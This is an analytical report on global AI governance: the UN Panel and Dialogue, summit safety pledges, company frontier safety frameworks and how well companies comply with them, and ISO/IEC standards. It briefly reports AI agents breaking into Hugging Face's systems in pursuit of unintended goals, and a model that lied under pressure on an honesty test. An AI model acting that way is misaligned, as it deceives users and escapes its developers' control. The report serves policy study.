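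In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", then describes how they infer outputs from inputs in wording close to the OECD's. The OECD had already stopped describing objectives as "human-defined" in its definition, and the Panel left out objectives entirely. Salvaggio argues that this hides the people who build the systems. The rest of the report makes the charge look overstated, since the Panel repeatedly attributes harm to developers' choices and warns that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. But lawmakers might copy this definition, as they did the OECD's, without the chapters around it.

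### The first Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report came out. *Dialogue as Governance*, an article on the blog of the European Journal of International Law by Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. It cites the UN's FAQ, but by late November the FAQ listed over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Either way, most of the world's governments attended, and their delegates included more than 60 ministers.

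El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. After plenary speeches, participants split into four thematic groups: opportunities, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. One government and one non-government representative chaired each group. Organizations and individuals had sent 1,532 written submissions beforehand.

The Dialogue is not a negotiation, so it produced no agreed text. The co-chairs published their own summary in September, with four areas of "emerging convergence":

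- AI holds promise for development, if governments weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

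Agreement on the first three points is not very informative, because no delegate in Geneva would oppose protecting children or call for wider divides. The fourth point is more substantive, and the US had in effect disputed it in February.

Guterres used the occasion to announce a pledge on child safety and a network for capacity-building, and to call for a global fund for AI. The network and the fund resemble the advisory body's recommendations from two years earlier, so at least one more of its proposals is being acted on. The UN also cites more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives in an online "Partnerships Hub". Submissions to the hub closed on 23 June, two weeks before the Dialogue began, so the discussions in Geneva cannot have caused any of them, though the prospect of the meeting may have encouraged a few.

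### What the delegations' statements reveal

Ayalew and his co-authors looked for common ground in the statements that delegations made in Geneva, and concluded that jurisdictions are divided over the need for a global approach based on human rights. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither do those of Türkiye, Japan, and a group of states that promotes cooperation on capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, however, called for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law".

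The divide over wording is real but is weaker evidence of a divide over policy. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China at the vote in February, so a member of the bloc can invoke human rights in its own statement while the bloc's text omits them. A joint statement contains only what all members will accept, so one reluctant government can keep a phrase out. Japan is an even clearer case because it has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, so its silence in Geneva more likely reflects a choice of emphasis than opposition.

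The format also limits what can be learned from the statements. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, they would have needed more than eight hours. Speakers with so little time read out prepared texts, and they may leave out a topic only because others were higher priorities. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned in January against letting the event become "two days of scripted national statements".

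Statements are more informative when the speaker has to sacrifice something to make them. The US forced a vote that it was certain to lose, with its allies in Europe and Asia on the other side. This is good evidence that its objection is serious. Drafting disputes, such as those in the talks on autonomous weapons, are informative for the same reason, but the Dialogue gave delegations no text to dispute.

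The same caution applies to the subject delegations agreed on. Ayalew and his co-authors identify the recurring theme as universal access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. They think, plausibly, that this theme suits the UN's development work and could lead to actual commitments. But governments that agree on "access" may want different things, such as chatbot subscriptions, models that local engineers can download and adapt, or the advanced chips needed to train models. They have also not had to say who would pay. Contributions to Guterres's proposed fund would be much better evidence of agreement than the speeches were.

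The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticizes part of this common ground, the assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself. It notes that sessions on opportunities and capacity came ahead of those on safety and human rights, and argues that the emphasis on access obscures which companies profit when a risky technology spreads. The co-chairs' summary answers part of this criticism by insisting on capacity as well as access, but it does not address who profits.

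### Independence, speed and government approval

Another international group of scientists assessed AI before the UN's Panel. The Bletchley summit commissioned the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, which appeared in an interim version in 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026 under the title *International AI Safety Report*. The IPCC, which has assessed climate research since 1988, is the model for both the Panel and the report.

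| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Climate change |
| Role of governments | They appoint the members | They nominate advisers who comment on drafts | They help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries |
| Time between main reports | One year | About one year | Six to seven years |
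| Do governments approve the text? | No | No | Yes, in the case of the summary for policymakers |

Government approval is slow, and Oweke notes that it has become harder at the IPCC as climate change has become more politicized. It also lets delegations soften findings they dislike. But a government that has approved a summary finds it awkward to dispute the science afterwards. Governments approved the AI Panel's members but not its findings, so any of them can dismiss a report without contradicting itself.

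The argument for speed is still strong for AI. If scientists had begun a report on the IPCC's schedule when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it would appear in about 2029. The AI Panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September, as heads of government were gathering in New York. It found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together in a real system: a goal that its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so.

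Oweke points out that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the Panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), shows some haste. It says that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but also that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a much broader claim than one incident can support. Even so, a careful assessment in 2029 would have been of little use to the leaders who met that week.

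The two AI reports are less independent than their separate origins suggest. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several central points, including the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations. The Panel does add breadth. It has members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and it covers languages, farming and jobs, which a safety report has less reason to discuss.

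Governments also have ways to influence the Panel, even though it has no approval procedure. Donors, so far Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, provide part of its funding, and the Panel acknowledges that it could not have worked without them. It has also offered to take on tasks that member states set. In February China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The Panel's July list of possible briefs did not include that subject, but in November it published a brief on it, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes. One finding is that developing frontier models is not the only route to AI capacity. The Panel may not have chosen the subject because of China's request, since many delegations raised it in Geneva and the Panel is supposed to take the Dialogue into account. Either way, governments seem to be influencing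 which questions the Panel answers, as they do with the IPCC. This is harmless as long as they do not influence the Panel's findings.

### Does universal membership bring legitimacy or only talk?

The case for a universal body starts with the countries that other bodies leave out. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* argues that the frameworks of the G7, G20, OECD and Council of Europe apply only to small groups of states, while people in the global South are among the most exposed to harm from AI and have had the least influence over the rules. At the UN, their governments have a seat by right, and small states have chaired the meetings. The UN presents the absence of negotiation as an advantage because it lets countries with few diplomats take part on an equal footing.

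Critics can point to the same feature. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) welcomes the Dialogue but acknowledges that it is not a regulatory body. A government can attend and speak for three minutes without committing to anything. The states with the most power over AI are also keeping other options open. The US rejects a UN role in governing AI, and China, which voted for the Panel, has founded WAICO. Wyckoff's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the UN forum as advancing while China pursues an alternative institutional structure.

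The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The first is concerned with who takes part in decisions, and the UN achieved its aim there by bringing 163 delegations to Geneva. The second is concerned with results, and so far the UN has produced little beyond a report, two briefs, a summary and some announcements. Participation matters less if no decisions are made. A country that had no influence over AI rules before July 2026 now has a forum in which to object to that, which has some value, but it has no more influence over the companies in California or Hangzhou than before.

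The Panel is more likely than the Dialogue to have an early effect. The Panel reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so a free and reasonably neutral summary could change what their ministries do. Showing such an effect would require a case in which officials used a finding they would not otherwise have had. This is harder than it looks because they already had access to the Safety Report. Such cases are most likely to be found in subjects that only the Panel covers in depth, such as testing AI in local languages, and among governments that trust a UN body more than a report that originated at a British summit.

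### The second Dialogue in May 2027

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The Panel will present its first full annual report at the Dialogue. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to co-chair it.

The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because the resolution instructs them to hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments will have to accept or reject specific words, and will voice objections they could leave unspoken in Geneva. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests using the Panel's work to guide the consultations. It also quotes the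 first co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

The common understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, but governments could change the Panel's mandate after reading only one annual report.

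## Compliance checks: summit pledges and the G7 code

Unlike the UN Dialogue, the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced agreed texts, as did the G7 with its code of conduct the same year, so outsiders can check whether anyone kept to them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of companies even accepted a deadline. Several organizations have since established fairly clearly what those companies delivered, but it is much less clear whether the companies would have done the same without the pledge.

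### From safety to investment

| Summit | Main commitment by governments | Endorsed by | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Identify the risks of frontier AI together | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Develop shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries and organizations | No | Yes |
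| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread AI's benefits through voluntary initiatives | 86 countries and two international organizations at first | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul, according to the UK government, ministers agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples included helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, so the most specific promise governments made at these summits seems to have lapsed at its first deadline.

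The French hosts replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title and announced about €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The US and the UK refused to sign the non-binding statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text had too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

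By the New Delhi summit, the focus had moved further towards investment and access. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits, and Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), though it listed voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Endorsements later reached 91.

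The rise from 28 countries to 86 is weak evidence of growing agreement, because the British hosts invited a small group, whereas India received representatives of more than 100 countries and asked less of them. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the part of the series that outsiders can check most easily. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, contains these main promises:

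- Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France.
- Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how the company chose them.
- Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme case, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- Assign people and resources to carry all this out.
- Report publicly on implementation, and explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all".

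The companies kept a great deal of discretion. Each sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards have brought a risk back below them. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, including in the commitments to consult governments about the thresholds and to test models during training. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

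Some of this discretion was reasonable. In 2024 there was no accepted way to measure how much a chatbot helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon, so a common numerical limit would have been arbitrary. But the discretion means a company can keep most of the pledge by writing a document and judging its own performance against it.

### Who published a framework

The simplest check is whether a signatory has published its framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list showed that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Six had not (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). Of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its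 devices.

METR credits 12 of 20 companies (60%) with publishing a framework, but it counts any published framework, however thin. The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter safety practices, was more demanding. In February 2025 it concluded that most of the original 16 companies had not delivered every component of the promise, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Its examples include Meta and xAI, both of which METR lists as having published frameworks. xAI had met the deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders.

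In December 2025 the same six companies had still not published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, found in July 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had signed the pledge but still not published a framework. Mistral has, however, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. It may therefore have given regulators a framework that it has not made public.

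### Taking xAI through a scoring scheme

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what the 12 published frameworks commit companies to do. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest possible standard). Definite commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher initially scored three of the four dimensions of risk management and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores.

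For xAI, the scheme works as follows. Each row of the table gives one example of the criteria behind the dimension's score.

| Dimension | Example of what the researchers looked for | What they found in xAI's framework | Score for the example | Score for the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | An account of how harm could come about | Five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI | 31% | 22% |
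| Risk analysis and evaluation | A statement of how much harm is intolerable | Over 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | 50% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | Security measures that protect the model from theft | A claim to have "appropriate information security standards", without details | 0% | 5% |
| Risk governance | Protection for staff who report breaches | Protection for whistleblowers, including some who go to government agencies | 75% | 16% |

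The four dimensions have equal weight, so xAI's overall score is their average, 16%. Anthropic came top with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

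xAI's score of 16% measures its framework against an ideal that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Many of the criteria, such as having an internal audit department, are not in the Seoul text, so the score is not the share of its Seoul promises that xAI kept. On a few points, though, the criteria and the pledge nearly match, and there the published frameworks leave out part of what the companies had promised to include. Signatories were supposed to explain how they had decided on their thresholds and to seek input from "trusted actors". None of the 12 companies describes a process for deciding how much risk it will accept, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on the question.

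During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions that were weaker in several places. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as an acceleration of AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, but changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company gave a clear justification, although the Seoul text requires public reasons for changes in approach.

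### Publishing a policy and following it

Stelling and colleagues scored only documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its own rules. A week after xAI published its August framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1. The framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The new model's rate was 71.9%, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on The Midas Project's monitoring. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. This is the clearest breach of a framework on record, since xAI set the limit itself and expressed it as a number, which left little room for interpretation.

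The xAI case also exposes a problem with incentives. Watchdogs could catch xAI breaking its rule because the rule was precise, while a company that had promised to avoid "unacceptable" dishonesty could have released the same model without contradicting itself. Raters reward precise commitments, but watchdogs punish companies for breaking them, so a company that cares mainly about its reputation may conclude that vague commitments are safer.

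Gallagher's other cases are less clear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards for such a model against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators found the wording clear. No independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

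The same month, Google released a Gemini update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from an earlier model's 31.1%. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then later told The Midas Project that it had also run additional ones. If this is true, Google followed its policy but didn't show that it had at the time.

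Anthropic changed its rule instead of breaking it. Its original policy was to pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". This is a serious argument against strict promises, because a company that must stop after a bad test result has a reason to want a reassuring one. Anthropic published its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires, but the change is harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model at all if the risks stay above the thresholds.

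The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Such pledges place no immediate limits on a company, and the companies backed away from them as their models became more capable and the limits became more likely to apply.

### Conduct as companies disclose it

An older set of pledges has been checked more systematically. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The Seoul text repeats nearly all of these commitments as "current best practices", so the check is also relevant to Seoul compliance by companies that signed both.

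In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the pledges. One was whether the company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question if they found enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

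Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security might have good reason to keep the details secret, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. Some of the low scorers also mostly use other companies' models, so they have few weights of their own to protect.

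OpenAI scored 83% here but 33% from SaferAI. The results are compatible because the two assessments used different tests. Wang and colleagues checked whether OpenAI could point to some activity under each promise, such as a reward for people who report security flaws. SaferAI checked whether OpenAI's written rules would satisfy a risk manager from another dangerous industry. Quoting a single compliance score for a company therefore means choosing between such tests.

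The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and relies more on judgement. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, including survey responses from five of the nine companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the subjects they knew, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

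The index records that Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. For Anthropic, at least, this finding comes from the company's own survey answer, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. A few indicators also measure cooperation with the institute's own causes, such as answering its survey or endorsing a statement it organized against superintelligence. These indicators are a small part of the total, and the low grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks do not depend on them.

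### The G7 code and its questionnaire

The G7 governments instead ask companies to describe their practices by answering a common set of questions. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, they launched the Hiroshima AI Process and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 points include testing for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on a system's limits, protecting it against theft, and labelling AI-generated content. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD in 2024 to find a way to monitor whether organizations applied the code. The resulting reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025.

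The original questionnaire has seven parts:

1. How the organization identifies and evaluates risks
2. How it manages them and keeps its systems secure
3. What it publishes about its systems
4. How it governs itself and handles incidents
5. How it helps people recognize AI-generated content
6. What research on safety and social risks it supports
7. How it uses AI for wider human benefit

A company might explain in the first part that it hires outside experts to attack a model before release. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not inspect the company to verify them.

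Nineteen organizations reported in the first batch, and 25 had reported by the end of the first round. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Fujitsu and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not report, although all three are based in G7 countries. In May 2026, fifteen months after the launch, the total was still 25, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

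The OECD's analysts, Perset and Fialho Esposito, examined 20 of the reports. According to a copy of the press release in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, many organizations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and AI tools that help with the testing. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, stressed that the answers varied widely, partly because the questions allowed free-form replies. A reader cannot tell whether a company that describes its tests in a paragraph does less testing than one that takes three pages. Hersey also noted that respondents cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This makes it harder to credit the code for the practices they reported, because companies may have adopted them to comply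 with the law.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework. It has a simpler structure, covers AI agents, and has different questions for organizations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use them. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organizations had already pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP, many small software firms and a preparatory school. Anthropic, which reported in the first round, is not on the list, and neither are Meta and xAI. The OECD set out to attract smaller organizations, and by that measure the growth is a success. But the larger total is weak evidence about the handful of companies that build frontier models, for which the G7 wrote much of the code. The OECD's next analysis will include reports that arrived by 1 September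 2026.

### Pressure or prior practice?

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that disclosure puts a company's reputation at stake. Once its promises are public, journalists, customers and its own staff can compare them with its conduct and with its rivals' promises, which should raise standards. Sceptics reply that companies pledge to do what they already do. There is some support for this view in the Seoul text, which describes part of its own content as current best practice.

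Publication dates are the best evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the pledge can account for at most nine of the 12. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, and all 12 were on METR's list by that March. At least seven therefore appeared within about three months, around the pledge's 10 February deadline. No major AI law set a similar deadline that winter. Some of these companies might have published eventually without the pledge, but the timing would be hard to explain.

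In China, signing the Seoul pledge made no visible difference. Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, and neither has published a framework. They score 0.88 and 0.87 out of 4.3 overall in the Future of Life Institute's index. The other two Chinese signatories, 01.AI and Minimax, had not published one by December 2025, and neither had DeepSeek, which never signed. Five companies are a small sample, but they all operate under the same national rules, which removes one obvious difference between signatories and non-signatories. Perhaps the pledge worked mainly where journalists and campaigners were likely to notice a missed deadline.

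The White House pledges give the sceptics better evidence. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and early signatories did better than late ones. The best-prepared companies may have signed first. Pledges may also take time to work, since early signatories had longer to act, while Apple had only five months. A single round of scores cannot separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues say that, from public information, it is highly uncertain what companies did to fulfil their promises.

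Repeated rankings should show whether concern for reputation makes companies more open, and the results here are discouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to last and second-to-last, according to Stanford University (2025). The researchers had changed the indicators, which can alter the order by itself. But Meta had also published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, and Google had been late with the documentation for Gemini 2.5. Google's public commitments did not secure timely disclosure, but they gave British lawmakers a standard to hold the company to when they questioned it about the delay.

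Legislation now complicates any further test of voluntary commitments. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a more detailed framework, but it did so as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Supporters of pledges can fairly claim this as a success, since legislators adopted a practice that companies had tried first. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that some people saw voluntary commitments as useful prototypes of policy. The binding requirements may be less thorough than the voluntary ones, however. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, which both Gallagher and SaferAI's researchers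 consider less complete than the company's voluntary policy.

Someone would have to look inside a company to find out whether its framework changes decisions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how outside reviewers could do this. They could grade each commitment as written, but vague ones would leave too much to interpretation. Alternatively, the company could first translate its commitments into specific controls, such as requiring a named executive to sign the test report before anyone releases a model. Reviewers would then check the records of each release.

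Such a review would establish compliance, but to show an effect, reviewers would need to find decisions that the framework changed, such as a postponed release or a safeguard that the safety team obtained despite the sales team's objections. They could find this evidence in internal emails and draft schedules, but almost never in public documents. G42 has committed to annual external audits, and Anthropic, in its policy at the time of SaferAI's study, committed to a review of procedural compliance about once a year. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardized external audits exist.

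An easier improvement would be to record what companies do before they sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months what they have done, especially anything they would not have done without the pledge. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate the effect of the pledge. A description of their practices on the day of signing would be harder to embellish, because nobody would yet know which changes would look impressive. The Seoul companies gave no such description. The Hiroshima reports could have served as one, since the OECD invites organizations to update them every year, but the OECD rewrote the questions after the first round.

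## Technical standards and joint testing of AI models

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge had to choose their own risk thresholds, partly because there was no agreed way to measure a dangerous ability. Two groups of technical bodies are trying to supply agreed methods. Standards organizations write specifications, and a company that adopts one can pay an auditor to check its compliance. Government institutes test models, and ten of them have worked together as a network since 2024. Hardly any of these bodies can order a developer to do anything, so their influence depends mostly on whether others use their work.

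### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, names four main bodies that write international AI standards: itself, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) and IEEE. ITU's members are governments, but companies can join its technical work, much of which concerns AI in telecommunications networks. At IEEE, participating engineers and firms vote on each standard. Its best-known AI work is a series on ethics in system design. ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies, with one member per country. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, dates from 2017 and covers the widest range of subjects. Around 40 countries vote in it, including the US and China.

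An ISO and IEC standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A national body or a committee proposes a subject. The countries that participate in the committee vote on it, and several of them must commit experts.
2. The experts write a working draft.
3. The participating countries comment and the experts revise, until the committee's leaders judge that there is consensus.
4. National bodies vote on the full draft in a 12-week ballot.
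5. If the draft then needs technical changes, they vote again on a final text.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

In both ballots, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If 30 participating countries vote and nobody else does, a draft with 21 votes in favour passes the first test with 70% support but fails the second, because the nine votes against are 30% of the total. Unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons, no single country has a veto, but a minority can still stop a text. The experts settle most of the wording before the ballots, and a country or company that wants a say at that stage has to pay people to attend meetings for years.

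SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023. It describes how an organization should run itself when it develops, sells or uses AI. The organization must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people, train staff, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. The organization chooses the controls that apply to it and justifies its choices in a "statement of applicability".

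### How a voluntary standard gains force

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but it becomes harder to avoid when someone with power over a company asks for it, and certification makes compliance easy to check. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), a brochure from a firm that offers certification, describes an audit of the company's documents, then an audit of whether staff follow them, and later surveillance audits. Private certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, another SC 42 standard, which sets rules for the auditors. According to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individuals, a single global body has overseen the mutual recognition of accreditation since January 2026, so a certificate from one country should count in another.

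Government procurement is probably the quickest way to give a voluntary requirement force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have some influence on AI policy but host no developer of frontier models. One example is Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI. Sellers must complete check sheets on testing and conformity, and the guideline calls for verification before release and again after a major model update. These requirements bind only companies that sell to the government, but a large buyer can change a product that everyone uses. Regulators can use existing powers in a similar way. The data protection commissioner in Dubai's international financial centre set up an AI certification scheme under an existing power to accredit certifiers.

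Trade law puts some pressure on governments to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their product regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that writes its own test for AI in medical devices may therefore have to defend it against a complaint. Following an ISO standard gives the government a presumption in its favour. The agreement covers only goods, so it has much less bearing on chatbots used over the internet.

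Standards have the strongest effect when legislation refers to them. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonized" standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance some other way. As Schwab and colleagues point out, the presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, and no harmonized standard for general-purpose models exists yet.

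### Adoption, and what a certificate shows

There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's chart of ISO's annual survey, covers 16 management standards but not this one. It shows 1,474,118 certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security, whose standard is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001.

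The certification market seems young. In March 2026, BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, announced that it was the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the American, British and Dutch authorities. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers for the standard by September. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that nearly all the accreditation bodies, certifiers and certified organizations are in rich countries. India's accreditation body has only recently started to adapt its framework, and documented uptake is minimal in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and most of South and Southeast Asia.

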